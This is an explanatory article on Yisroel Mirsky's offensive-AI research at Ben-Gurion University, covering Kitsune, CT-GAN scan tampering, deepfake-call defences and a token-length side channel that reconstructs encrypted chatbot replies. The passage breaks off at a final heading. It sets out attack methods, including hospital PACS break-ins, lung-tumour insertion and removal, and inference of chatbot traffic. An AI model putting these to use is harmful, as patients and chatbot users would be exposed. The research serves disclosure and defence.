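# Yisroel Mirsky: career and research of the head of Ben-Gurion University's Offensive AI Research Lab

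## Training, posts and collaborators

Yisroel Mirsky is a computer security researcher at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev (BGU) in Be'er Sheva, Israel, where he heads the Offensive AI Research Lab. Offensive AI is the malicious use of artificial intelligence. It includes attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting a model's training data, and attacks that use AI, such as phone calls in a cloned voice. Mirsky works on both kinds of attack and on defences against them. He is known for Kitsune, a program that detects intrusions into computer networks, and for CT-GAN, which adds signs of disease to medical scans or removes them. He and his students also showed that an eavesdropper can read encrypted chatbot replies from the sizes of the messages that carry them. His recent research is on what scammers and network intruders can do with large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting neural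 networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### Doctoral work at Ben-Gurion University

Mirsky received his doctorate from Ben-Gurion University (BGU) in 2018 for a thesis titled "Online Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Securing the Internet of Things". The university lists Yuval Elovici and Bracha Shapira as his supervisors. An anomaly detection algorithm learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, so the defender needs no prior example of the attack. An online algorithm learns from data as they arrive, without first storing them. Both properties suit the Internet of Things, the networked cameras, sensors and household appliances that have little computing power to spare for their own protection.

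The publications that Mirsky lists on his website begin in 2015, three years before the degree. One of the earliest, written with Shapira, Elovici and Lior Rokach, describes pcStream, an algorithm that sorts a continuous stream of data into recurring situations. Much of this group's work used smartphone data. Its members published a dataset of phone activity for security research in 2016 and a method for spotting anomalies in phone data in 2017. Rokach and Shapira also worked with him on recognising a phone's owner from sequences of touch gestures. Asaf Shabtai, a co-author of the dataset, became his regular collaborator on network traffic. The two worked with Elovici on Kitsune, on a study of hijacked household devices, and on a technique that detects an eavesdropper on a local network by analysing echoes.

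Mirsky studied attacks with Mordechai Guri, who worked on air-gapped computers, which their owners keep off the internet to protect the data on them. BitWhisper (2015) used heat to pass signals between two such computers standing near each other, and GSMem (2015) sent data out over mobile-phone frequencies. These techniques give malicious software that is already on a machine a way to get data out, which is a narrower threat than the term "air-gap attack" may suggest. In 2017 Guri, Mirsky and Elovici analysed how an attacker could overwhelm the US 911 emergency system with traffic from many sources at once, and how to limit such an attack. Mirsky and Guri returned to the problem in a 2020 journal article.

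Elovici was Mirsky's one constant collaborator in these years, as his supervisor and as a co-author in almost every line of work. He also belonged to the group in which Ben Nassi and Mirsky studied driver-assistance systems in 2020 and 2021. The group studied "phantoms", images shown for a fraction of a second that a car's software mistakes for real objects, and the use of compromised advertisements to show them to a Tesla.

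### Georgia Tech

After his doctorate, Mirsky spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow in Wenke Lee's research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta. The dates of the fellowship and his post at BGU are hard to separate because papers from 2020 and 2021 list both institutions beside his name, and an RSA Conference speaker biography is headed "Postdoctoral Fellow, Georgia Tech" but calls him a BGU lecturer in the text. Working in Lee's group shifted his research from network traffic to the internals of programs.

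An analyst who receives a suspicious program usually has only the compiled binary, and may need hours to work out which parts do the harm. A model could learn to identify those parts from labelled examples, but labelling enough of them takes too much work. In *DeepReflect* (2021), Downing, Mirsky and colleagues avoided the labels by using an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input and rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on harmless software rebuilds unfamiliar code badly, so the analyst can start with the functions it rebuilt worst. This applies the principle of the thesis to code. The tool is meant to help analysts, who still have to do the reverse engineering themselves. Downing and colleagues compared the autoencoder with SHAP, an established method for explaining a model's output that does need labelled data. In *Anomaly Detection Method of Malicious Function Based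 on Binary Reconstruction*, Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a successor that found the same share of malicious functions as DeepReflect, about 80%, with a false-positive rate almost 16 percentage points lower.

*VulChecker* (Mirsky, Macon and colleagues, 2023) helps programmers find accidental vulnerabilities in source code. Earlier deep-learning tools could flag a function or a larger region of code as vulnerable, but they didn't identify the type of bug or its exact location. VulChecker represents the code as a graph and uses a trained model to identify both the instruction at fault and the type of flaw. It also found an exploitable zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's developers, which Mirsky and colleagues reported to them. According to lecture slides from Sharif University of Technology, the tool produces almost no false positives and outperforms commercial products,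 but the slides are a summary of the paper, not an independent test. Six of the eight authors worked at Georgia Tech or its research institute, so the collaboration with Lee outlasted the fellowship.

The third product of the Atlanta years was a survey of deepfakes. Mirsky and Lee (2020), in *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes*, define a deepfake as "believable media generated by a deep neural network". For images of people they distinguish four types:

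- reenactment, in which one person's movements drive another person's face or body;
- replacement, of which the face swap is the familiar case;
- editing, which changes an attribute such as age or clothing;
- synthesis, which creates a person who does not exist.

The survey concentrates on reenactment and replacement because these give an attacker control over somebody's identity. The attacker can then pose as someone in a live call to ask a colleague for money, or place a victim in a pornographic video. Much of the survey is a technical guide to the neural networks involved. A generative adversarial network, for example, has a generator that produces fakes and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real samples. The two improve against each other until the fakes are hard to distinguish, after which the maker keeps only the generator. Mirsky and Lee also review detection methods and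 their weaknesses, and they count 3 papers on the subject in 2017 and more than 250 between 2018 and 2020.

They distinguish deepfakes, which are meant to fool people, from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. An adversarial input, such as an image with a few altered pixels, is meant to fool a model. Mirsky's later work moves between the two areas, and the broader term offensive AI covers both.

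### The lab and the present post

Mirsky returned to BGU as a member of its Department of Software and Information Systems Engineering, with support from the Zuckerman STEM Leadership Program, which funds academic researchers. He planned to spend the money on computing equipment, conference travel, and master's and doctoral students, whom Israel's technology industry might otherwise hire first. According to the program's biography of him, the US Food and Drug Administration and several health organisations turned to his publications for guidance, a health information company brought him to Singapore as a consultant, and he held seven patents with two more pending. These claims may well be right, but the program was presenting its own scholar, and the biography does not identify the guidance or name the company.

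The Offensive AI Research Lab dates its founding to 2020. In *What is Offensive AI?*, the lab says it aims to give defenders the upper hand instead of merely "patching" each new problem, which requires anticipating what attackers will do next. In practice this means building attacks, and the lab describes its members as "researchers and hackers". It aims to find and mitigate AI threats "before they become mainstream". An early priority was the threat of real-time deepfakes in social engineering, the manipulation of people into handing over money or information. The Zuckerman biography gives the example of a scammer who phones elderly people in the voices of their children.

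Students and other junior members of the lab are first authors on much of what followed. Lior Yasur, Guy Frankovits and Fred Grabovski worked with Mirsky on Deepfake CAPTCHA (2023), a method for preventing fake calls. Guy Amit and Moshe Levy wrote with him on stealing datasets through a model's training, and Maor Biton Dor on copying a model efficiently. Roy Weiss led the paper on eavesdropping on chatbots and contributed to a defence against automated callers. In *Token Mines*, Pasternak, Ashkenazy and colleagues look for sequences of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, that corrupt the model's internal state and make it break down. Someone who suspects that a caller is a machine could test this by using such a sequence in the conversation. The main partner outside Israel is Gilad Gressel of Amrita University in India, who led a 2024 discussion paper on automating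 scams with language models and joined the lab's work on protecting fingerprint systems.

Published biographies differ on Mirsky's rank because some are old. His website still lists him as a "tenure-track lecturer" in the software engineering department, as does an undated page from Ben-Gurion University's cyber centre. He has since received tenure. The announcement of Ben-Gurion University's *S³ Seminar* (2025), held that November to inaugurate a new Institute of Software Systems and Security, lists him as a "tenured senior lecturer" in the institute. But when he won a Starting Grant from the European Research Council in 2025, the university described him as a "tenured Assistant Professor" and still named the old department. Biographies for talks at Stanford in February 2026 and in Berlin that April give his rank as "assistant professor" and his affiliation as the new institute.

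These titles describe one post, since "assistant professor" is a common American-style rendering of senior lecturer, the rank above lecturer in Israeli universities. Mirsky holds the post with tenure in the institute, which belongs to BGU's Stein Faculty of Computer and Information Science, and still heads the lab. The university's current staff page confirms his faculty and institute, and describes him in Hebrew as a laboratory head and senior member of the academic staff.

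### The study of offensive AI

*The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (Mirsky, Demontis et al., 2023) is the fullest statement of what the lab studies. It defines offensive AI as any "use or abuse of AI" for a malicious end. Use means AI as the attacker's tool, and abuse means turning the victim's own AI against it. Mirsky wrote the paper with ten researchers from BGU, the University of Cagliari, Microsoft, Nanyang Technological University, Purdue University, Georgia Tech and the Italian security company Pluribus One. They include Elovici and Lee, as well as Ambra Demontis and Battista Biggio of Cagliari, who specialise in adversarial machine learning.

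To find out what an attacker could do with AI, the group started from MITRE ATT&CK, a public matrix that sorts intruders' tactics into 14 steps, from reconnaissance to damage. Mirsky and colleagues explained in a first version, from 2021, that five academic workgroups divided the steps by expertise. Each searched the literature for ways in which AI had helped, or could help, with its steps, and the workgroups then checked one another's work. The published version lists 32 capabilities, grouped into automation, campaign resilience, credential theft, exploit development, information gathering, social engineering and stealth. Some, such as voice cloning for fraud, had already been used in real crimes, while others, such as fingerprint deepfakes that can open many partial-print scanners, existed only as research.

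A panel then rated the capabilities. It had 35 members, 16 from academia and 19 from industry, with government agencies counted under industry. The 2021 version gives the arithmetic. Panellists scored each capability from 1 to 7 on four aspects, which the group rescaled to run from 0 to 1: the attacker's profit from using AI (P), how achievable the attack is (A), how easily a defender can defeat it (D) and the harm it does (H). The threat score is

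T = H × ½(P + A) / D

The average of profit and achievability represents the attacker's motivation. Risk is motivation divided by defeatability, and threat is risk multiplied by harm. A threat score above 1 counts as significant. Since harm cannot exceed 1, a capability can pass that mark only if motivation is greater than defeatability. For example, an attack that scores 0.8 for profit, 0.6 for achievability, 0.5 for defeatability and 0.9 for harm has a motivation of 0.7, a risk of 1.4 and a significant threat score of 1.26.

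By this measure, 19 of the 32 capabilities were significant. Academics and industry members both ranked impersonation first, chiefly because of deepfakes in phishing calls, and social engineering was the most threatening category overall. Academics ranked the spoofing of fingerprint and face recognition second, while industry members left it out of their top ten and worried more about AI that reverse-engineers software to steal its design or find its weaknesses. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that academics know the flaws of biometric systems well, while companies do not see physical infiltration as a leading threat.

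The ranking is less reliable than the list itself. The 2021 version, which had only 22 panellists, had put exploit development ahead of social engineering, and panellists from industry ranked reverse engineering first. It estimated a margin of error of about 20%, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and several panellists came from the authors' own institutions. The most reliable result is impersonation's first place, since it led the combined ranking in both versions.

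The forecast is now the most dated part of the paper. The authors expected AI to help attackers mainly at the start of an intrusion and in causing damage at the end, because AI was "not mature enough to create agents able to carry on attacks" without human supervision. They did not expect that, in the near future, software could navigate an organisation's varied systems on its own. Their final manuscript is dated 30 November 2022, and ChatGPT went public at the end of that month. LLM agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can carry out a task in several steps, came later.

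*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), a review of AI in authorised break-ins, treats the 2022 study as a record of the field before language models. It finds that these models have sped up the adoption of machine learning for attacks and fulfilled some of the study's predictions. It lists adapting an attack to its surroundings and choosing the next machine to target among the capabilities that researchers have since covered well. Both belong to the middle of an intrusion, where the 2022 study had predicted AI would be of little use for some time. Mirsky has also revised his own account. The abstract of his 2026 talk at Stanford and Berlin, *Offensive AI Is Here. Now What?*, describes attackers and defenders alike as moving "from simple scripts to autonomous LLM agents".

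## Early research: detecting network intrusions and faking medical scans

Before he founded the lab, Mirsky published Kitsune, an intrusion detector, in 2018 and CT-GAN, a program that alters medical scans, in 2019. He wrote both papers with Elovici. Kitsune applies the approach of Mirsky's doctoral thesis to network traffic.

### Kitsune

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic and alerts an administrator to signs of an attack. Organisations usually install one at their internet gateway, where it can't detect an attacker moving between machines inside the network. In *Kitsune*, Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) designed a detector light enough to run on ordinary routers throughout the network. That ruled out the usual neural-network approach, in which an expert labels examples of normal and malicious traffic and a powerful computer trains on them. An hour of traffic can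 contain millions of packets, the small units in which networks send data, and a router can't store them all. Labels are also expensive and go out of date as attacks change. Kitsune therefore learns from each packet once, without labels, and then discards it.

A packet means little in isolation. A request to open a connection may be routine, or it may be one of millions sent to overwhelm a server. Kitsune supplies the context by keeping running totals of packet sizes, counts and delays for each sender and each pair of communicating machines. Older traffic fades from these totals by the factor

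d(t) = 2^(−λt)

where t is the time since the last packet and λ sets the speed of forgetting. If λ is 1 and time is in seconds, a total halves every second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera sends a packet of 100 bytes and a second later one of 400 bytes. The older packet now counts as half a packet, so the running average is (50 + 400) / 1.5 = 300 bytes, where a plain average would be 250. Kitsune computes 23 statistics of this kind over each of five time spans, from a tenth of a second to a minute, which gives 115 features per packet.

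During training it also measures which features rise and fall together, and sorts them into groups no larger than a limit set by the user. Each group gets its own small autoencoder, the kind of network that DeepReflect later applied to program code. The middle layer has about three-quarters as many neurons as there are inputs, so the autoencoder can't simply copy its input and has to learn how the features normally relate. Kitsune measures how badly it rebuilds each packet's features with the root mean squared error:

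RMSE(x, y) = √( Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / n )

Here x is the group's n features and y is the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Another autoencoder takes the errors from all the groups as input and learns which combinations are normal. Its own RMSE is the packet's final anomaly score. The simplest alarm threshold is the highest score from training.

A tiny version might have two groups of two features each. The numbers are again invented, and the example omits the rescaling of values between layers. A packet arrives with the values (0.5, 0.9) in one group, and that group's autoencoder returns (0.4, 0.2). The differences are 0.1 and 0.7, so the error is √((0.01 + 0.49) / 2) = 0.5. The other group looks ordinary and has an error of 0.1. In training the two errors rose and fell together, so the final autoencoder rebuilds the pair (0.5, 0.1) as (0.3, 0.3). Both differences are 0.2, so the score is 0.2.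 If the highest score in training was 0.08, Kitsune raises an alarm because this score exceeds it.

Many small autoencoders need less computation than one large one. On a single core of a Raspberry Pi, an inexpensive hobbyist computer, Mirsky and colleagues raised the processing speed from about 1,000 packets a second with one autoencoder to about 5,400 with 35.

They tested detection on two networks. On a surveillance system with eight cameras, they recorded eight attacks, including a scan for weaknesses, floods of requests that disabled a camera, a false clip inserted into a live video feed and a physical wiretap. On the other network, which had three PCs and nine household devices such as a thermostat and a baby monitor, they infected a security camera with Mirai, malware that takes over poorly protected devices and uses them to look for more victims. They trained each detector on the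 start of each recording, usually the first million packets, and tested it on the rest. Kitsune did better overall than two other methods that learn from data as they arrive. It also came close to two methods that could process the whole training set repeatedly, and on six of the nine recordings it balanced missed attacks and false alarms better than one of them, a Gaussian mixture model.

Kitsune relies on its training traffic being clean, so an intruder already in the network at installation may pass as normal. Mirsky and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended running Kitsune alongside a conventional detector that looks for known attacks.

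### A simpler detector on the same data

The best-known criticism of Kitsune concerns the Mirai recording. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from the field's leading conferences, including Kitsune, and found at least three of ten common pitfalls in each. One pitfall is failing to compare a new method with a simple one. To show why this matters, they built a detector that only counts packets in a sliding ten-second window. It raises an alarm when the count is more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the lower quartile or above the upper one, which is the standard boxplot rule for outliers.

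| Detector | AUC | Attack packets caught at 0.1% false positives | Attack packets caught with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Packet count | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random attack packet a higher score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The other columns matter more in practice, because a false-positive rate of 0.1% means a false alarm every second on a network that carries 1,000 packets a second.

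The packet count performed better because the attack was conspicuous. Traffic surged when the infection began, 74 minutes into the recording, and all normal activity seemed to stop then, even though the other devices were still on the network. Arp and colleagues suspect that the recording merged separate observations. They expect a real infection to make up only a tiny share of a network's traffic. They caution that their result doesn't show that a packet count would catch Mirai on real networks, or that Kitsune would miss other attacks.

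The criticism is fair but narrow. Results on the Mirai recording can't justify using an ensemble of neural networks, least of all on devices with little computing power. But the comparison didn't cover the eight camera attacks, some of which should be harder to detect by counting packets. A wiretap, for instance, mainly changes the timing of packets, which Kitsune tracks. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the 30 papers' authors. They received 49 replies, covering 13 papers, and every respondent agreed that their own paper might suffer from at least one pitfall. The replies were anonymous, so we can't tell from the survey whether any of Kitsune's authors took part.

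### CT-GAN

One of the surveillance attacks put false footage into a live camera feed. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed that malware could similarly falsify a CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray image built from hundreds of slices. The team included Ilan Shelef of Soroka University Medical Center. They suggested that an attacker might want to drive a political candidate out of a race with a false cancer diagnosis, support an insurance claim, sabotage research or kill a patient by hiding a real tumour.

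CT-GAN uses two generative adversarial networks, one to add lung cancer to a scan and one to remove it. A full scan can contain more than 157 million points, too many for the networks to handle, so the program works on a small cube of tissue. It blanks out the centre of the cube, and a generator fills the gap to match the surrounding anatomy. The generator that adds cancer was trained on real nodules (small round growths) between 10 and 16 mm across, so it fills the gap with a nodule of similar size. The generator that removes cancer was trained on tissue with only tiny benign nodules, so it fills the gap with healthy-looking lung. The program then adds noise to match the scanner's, blends the edges and pastes the cube back into the scan.

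The training data came from a free public collection of 888 scans, which had only 169 suitable large nodules. Mirsky and colleagues flipped, shifted and rotated these to make 11,323 training samples. Each network took 26 hours to train on one graphics card. Once trained, the networks can tamper with a scan in milliseconds without human help, so malware could do it on a hospital network with no internet connection, before a radiologist opens the scan.

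The scans were not hard to reach. Hospitals store them in a standard format called DICOM on a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a network that connects scanners, a central server and radiologists' workstations. Health-care security policy had focused much more on keeping records private than on making sure nobody altered them. In a quick search, Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet. A Harvard team had reported 2,774 unprotected servers in 2016, 719 of which would accept a connection from anyone, according to Health Imaging's *How Secure Is That Scanner?*

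With a hospital's permission, the CT-GAN team also tried a break-in. They waited one night for the cleaners to open the doors, then took 30 seconds to connect a Raspberry Pi between a CT scanner's workstation and the network. They could control the device wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. When they scanned a medical dummy, they found that the scanner sent two copies of the images, one unencrypted and the other over an encrypted protocol that still left the contents readable. Within ten minutes they had also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff members. The supplier of the hospital's PACS software, which had over 2,000 installations worldwide, told them that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice".

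#### The radiologists' test

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 complete lung scans without knowing the purpose of the study. The team had added cancer to 30 scans and removed it from another 30. Of the 20 unaltered scans, ten showed real cancer and ten were healthy. The radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings of the unaltered scans. On the altered ones, they diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and declared healthy 94% of those whose tumours CT-GAN had removed. They thought that all of the added tumours needed follow-up and that a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

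The team then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans, five of each kind. The added tumours still fooled them 60% of the time, and the removals 87%. The radiologists had low confidence and often called real features fake. But one noticed a pattern that revealed several fakes, so training might help radiologists detect added tumours.

*CT-GAN* also gives higher success rates of 99.2% and 95.8% before the warning, and 70% and 90% after it. Judging by the arithmetic, these averages appear to include a fourth reader, a prize-winning AI for lung cancer screening, and to assume that the attack always fooled it. In the table of diagnoses, however, the AI still found cancer in 4 of the 30 scans with removals, and the radiologists missed it in 81 of 90 readings, or 90%. These differences don't affect the main finding.

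The small sample is a more serious limit. After the warning, each rate comes from three radiologists reading five scans each, so 60% is 9 readings out of 15. Mirsky and colleagues argue that more radiologists would probably not change the result, because the three agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). That agreement shows that the fakes consistently convinced these three, but not how specialists with 20 years of experience would do. All the scans came from one collection and concerned one disease, and three-quarters of those in the blind test were fakes, a far higher share than any hospital would have.

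A cruder attack, which automatically pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans, did much worse. The radiologist with five years of experience identified all ten as fake, but also called three of ten real scans fake. The network's ability to fit a tumour to its surroundings therefore made its fakes harder to detect.

### Protecting scans and detecting fakes

Mirsky and colleagues thought the best defence was a digital signature, a code that the scanner attaches to each file and that no longer matches if anyone changes the contents. The DICOM standard already supported signatures, but the team had never seen a hospital use them. In *DICOM images have been hacked! Now what?* (2019), published in a radiology journal, Desjardins, Mirsky and five colleagues set out what hospitals and manufacturers would need to do. The group included radiologists, security researchers and people responsible for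 security in the DICOM standard. According to an interview in Healthcare Innovation's *Imaging Systems Vulnerable to Cyberattack*, little of this was in place because manufacturers thought medical images were safe and had left many of the standard's security features out of their products, and because signatures and encryption need a cumbersome system for issuing, storing and recovering keys.

A signature also works no matter how realistic the fake is. For older scans that have no signature, someone has to examine the image itself. Forensic tools for ordinary photographs don't suit CT scans well, because they often look for a camera's characteristic noise, and the way a CT scanner computes its image changes the noise. Mirsky and colleagues tried one such tool on their altered scans in 2019, and it didn't work without modification.

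*Back-in-Time Diffusion* (Grabovski, Yasur and colleagues, 2025) presents the lab's own method for detecting altered scans. A diffusion model normally creates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The lab's method applies the removal process to a suspect scan, as if the scan were an unfinished image, and uses the result to judge how abnormal the scan is. Like Kitsune, it is an anomaly detector. The researchers tested it on CT scans altered by CT-GAN, and on CT and MRI scans altered by Stable Diffusion, a widely available image generator. It reached an average AUC of 0.90 for added tumours, against 0.79 for the best competing detector of its type, and 0.96 for removed tumours, against 0.91.

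In the 2024 preprint, the detector's AUC for tumours removed by CT-GAN is about 0.55, barely better than guessing. The 0.96 average for removals must exclude that test, since even perfect scores on the other two would bring the average of all three to only 0.85. Grabovski and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that their detector, like all the others they tried, performs poorly on these scans. The lab's 2025 detector therefore could not reliably catch CT-GAN's removals, which are arguably more dangerous than its additions because a patient with a hidden tumour may go without treatment.

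Image generators have since become much easier to use. CT-GAN required a specially trained network, but researchers later made convincing fake X-rays with GPT-4o, an older general-purpose OpenAI model. According to Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, only 41% of radiologists who didn't know about the fakes noticed anything unusual, and those with more years of experience were no better at spotting them. This makes it less likely that experienced radiologists would have detected CT-GAN's fakes, although a flat X-ray is easier to fake than a tumour that has to look right in every slice of a CT scan.

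Research on detection is still at an early stage. Li and colleagues wrote in *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) that few studies had looked at medical deepfakes. Two papers on detectors from the summer of 2026 cite Back-in-Time Diffusion. *HexMIL* covers altered CT scans, and *The K-Space Signature* analyses an image's frequencies. Back-in-Time Diffusion's published results cover only CT-GAN and Stable Diffusion, so they are weak evidence of how well it detects fakes from newer generators. Digital signatures remain the sounder defence for any hospital that can manage the keys.

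### Deepfake CAPTCHA

The lab took a different approach to fake phone calls. As voice cloning improves, it leaves fewer flaws for a detector to find. Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, proposed making the flaws worse by asking the caller for a sound that cloning software handles badly, such as a hummed tune, a laugh or a sung phrase. The method adapts the CAPTCHAs that ask web users to recognise distorted letters or pictures. An earlier version, *DF-Captcha* (2022), argued that inventing new challenges is easier than building a generator that can meet them.

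A suspicious caller first gives a name, then hears a randomly chosen task and has about a second to begin. The system makes four checks:

- whether the response came quickly enough;
- whether it sounds real;
- whether it contains the task;
- whether the voice is still the one that gave the name.

The last check is meant to stop an attacker from switching off the voice cloner and doing the task in person. Clapping and knocking are weaker tasks because they don't use a voice, so an attacker can turn the cloner off for a moment or mix in the sound from a second microphone. Humming and singing are harder to get around because the sound has to come from the impersonated voice.

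Yasur and colleagues first checked whether cloned voices were good enough to be a threat. They played 90 short clips, 60 of them fake, to 41 volunteers who knew to expect fakes, and most couldn't tell the difference. They then tested the defence on the two best cloning models. Depending on the task, it classified calls correctly 91% to 100% of the time, compared with 71% for existing detectors without a challenge. Few people will want to do a task such as singing on a call with their bank, however, and the defence can only expose a voice generated live. Yasur and colleagues suggest using it to screen unknown callers or people who join confidential meetings.

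The five cloning models in the study date from 2019 to 2021, so the 91% to 100% does not measure success against the voice cloners of 2025 and 2026. The tasks worked because those models had learned from ordinary speech and had to respond within a second. A faster model trained on singing, laughter and emotional speech would undermine many of them. Yasur and colleagues expected some of the limits to last for a while, particularly the difficulty of finding recordings of a victim doing anything other than talking, but they gave no guarantee for future systems. Anyone who relies on the method now would need to test its tasks on current voice cloners and replace any tasks that no longer produce audible distortion.

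## Reading encrypted chatbot replies from message sizes

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss et al., 2024) disclosed the lab's method of reading encrypted chatbot replies from message sizes. Anyone who can watch the traffic, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can measure these sizes. Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel because the information comes from how a system behaves rather than from the protected content. Mirsky and Guy Amit wrote the paper with Roy Weiss and Daniel Ayzenshteyn, who later studied AI intruders.

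### How the leak works

A language model generates its reply one token at a time. In English, a token is often a whole word with the space before it, though a long word may take several tokens and a punctuation mark usually has its own. A full reply takes a while to generate, so most chatbots stream it, meaning the server sends each token as soon as the model produces it.

Encryption scrambles what a message says but barely changes its length. Under TLS, the standard protection for web traffic, the encrypted message is normally as long as the original plus a constant. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the whole reply so far in every message, so each message was longer than the last by exactly the length of the new token:

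tᵢ = |mᵢ| − |mᵢ₋₁|

Here tᵢ is the length of a token and |mᵢ| is the size of the message that delivers it. For example, a chatbot might send the reply "I need more details about your rash." in messages that each carry 100 bytes (an invented figure) of data besides the token.

| Newest token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message size (bytes) | 101 | 106 | 111 | 119 | 125 | 130 | 135 | 136 |
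| Increase | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The eavesdropper sees only the message sizes but can calculate the bottom row by subtraction. "Need" counts as five characters because its token includes a space.

Other services sent each token by itself, so the eavesdropper subtracts the constant from each packet's size to get the token's length. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example in which a 95-byte packet carried "Port" and the next, of 93 bytes, carried "ug", together the start of "Portugal". Subtracting 91 bytes from each gives lengths of 4 and 2.

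### From lengths to text

Many sentences fit the same lengths. Weiss and colleagues give the example of "She has a ___ and a ___", with a four-letter noun in the first blank and a five-letter noun in the second. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, which makes 880 × 905 = 796,400 possible sentences. (The preprint and the published paper both misprint the product as 795,600.) A paragraph has far more possibilities, and Weiss and colleagues used three aids to narrow them.

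The researchers trained a language model to translate token lengths into English. They started with T5, an existing model that can translate between languages, and added a new vocabulary item for each token length. The training was essential, since GPT-4 did far worse when they only described the task and asked for a solution.

The attack also uses the context of earlier sentences. It first splits the list of token lengths into segments of roughly a sentence each, using one-character tokens as markers. These are almost always punctuation marks, since even the word "a" usually comes with a space. One copy of the model predicts the text of the first segment, and a second copy predicts each later segment using the previous prediction as context. For example, a sentence about how to apply an itch cream may well be followed by one about how often to use it. For each segment, the attack generates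 several candidates and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

The third aid was the assistant's writing style. ChatGPT tended to open a recipe with something like "Certainly! Here's a simple and classic recipe", and an attacker can collect thousands of such replies as an ordinary customer. Weiss and colleagues trained the attack on GPT-4's answers to general questions, from a public collection of about 570,000 dialogues. When they trained it on general text instead, the success rate on opening segments fell from about 53% to 5%, so the attack depended heavily on knowing how the assistant writes. The rate also fell, to 28%, for questions on topics outside the training collection.

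### What the attack recovered

Weiss and colleagues examined more than a dozen services and found that all but Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot leaked token lengths. They then ran the full attack on traffic from four services: ChatGPT in a web browser, the customised chatbots in OpenAI's marketplace, OpenAI's API (which lets other companies' software use its models) and Microsoft Copilot.

To score a guess, they had another neural network turn the original and the guess into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured the cosine similarity between them:

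φ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score, φ, is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, and falls as the angle between them grows. To find out what score amounts to a breach of privacy, Weiss and colleagues showed 50 pairs of sentences to 100 people online. Most people thought the guess gave away the content or topic of the original when φ was above about 0.5. Weiss and colleagues therefore count a topic as inferred when φ exceeds 0.5. They describe a reply as accurately reconstructed when φ exceeds 0.9, which allows for some wrong words.

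The March 2024 preprint reported reconstructing 29% of replies and inferring the topic of 55%. The version published at the USENIX Security conference that August lowered these figures to 27% and 53%. The published figures cover only the opening segment of each reply.

| Test | Topic inferred (φ > 0.5) | Reconstructed (φ > 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GPT-4 replies, opening segment | 52.8% | 27.1% |
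| The same replies in full | 38.0% | 8.8% |
| OpenAI marketplace, opening segment | 50.3–53.0% | 22.9–25.8% |
| ChatGPT in a browser, opening segment | 35.6–38.2% | 13.7–15.6% |
| Microsoft Copilot, opening segment | 30.2–40.9% | 5.9–17.4% |
| OpenAI API, opening segment | 17.7% | 5.1% |

The first two rows come from stored text with every token length intact, and the others come from network traffic. The ranges arise because servers sometimes grouped several tokens into one message, which made the attack harder. The attack did worst on the API, which always sent tokens in pairs.

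The abstract's claim of reconstructing "27% of an AI assistant's responses" is therefore too strong, since the figure for entire replies is about 9%. Openings are easier to reconstruct because they are the most formulaic part of a reply, but they can still be revealing because a chatbot often begins by restating the question.

The threshold for inferring a topic is also low. One original sentence was about alcohol harming "liver function", and the attack produced "sleep patterns" instead. This scored 0.66, which counts as a success. An eavesdropper would have learned that the user was asking about alcohol and health, but would have been wrong about the complaint. The security company Kaspersky, in *How hackers can read your chats with ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot*, doubts that the method could reliably recover names, numbers or addresses. It also expects the attack to work less well outside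 English, and hardly at all in Russian, where tokens are about 2.5 times shorter. Kaspersky did not test this, but it is plausible because short tokens differ less in length. Weiss and colleagues had assumed English throughout.

### The warning and the first fixes

Weiss and colleagues began contacting the vendors on 1 February 2024 and disclosed the attack publicly on 14 March. In the published paper, they and Mirsky call it "a practical and perilous threat" that could compromise the privacy of millions of people. They report that the vendors acknowledged and patched the problem within a month, except for Anthropic, Perplexity, Writesonic and CKSource, which did not answer six weeks of messages. OpenAI, Cloudflare and Quora paid them bug bounties.

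The researchers had suggested three remedies: adding random padding to each message, which uses more bandwidth; sending tokens in groups, which makes the text appear less smoothly; or holding back the reply until it is complete, which makes the user wait. Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies and relays requests to other providers, chose padding. It added a field containing a random number of meaningless characters to every message, so that the message's size no longer revealed the token's length.

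Cloudflare took the risk seriously. Its engineers reproduced the lab's examples but found that accuracy "varied immensely" with other replies and models. They also pointed out that an eavesdropper cannot check a guess against the true text. A fluent guess may nearly match the original or have only conjunctions in common with it. The model's confidence helps rank the guesses but does not confirm any of them. The attack is therefore poor evidence of what one person said, though it could still help someone decide whom to investigate further.

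### Whisper Leak

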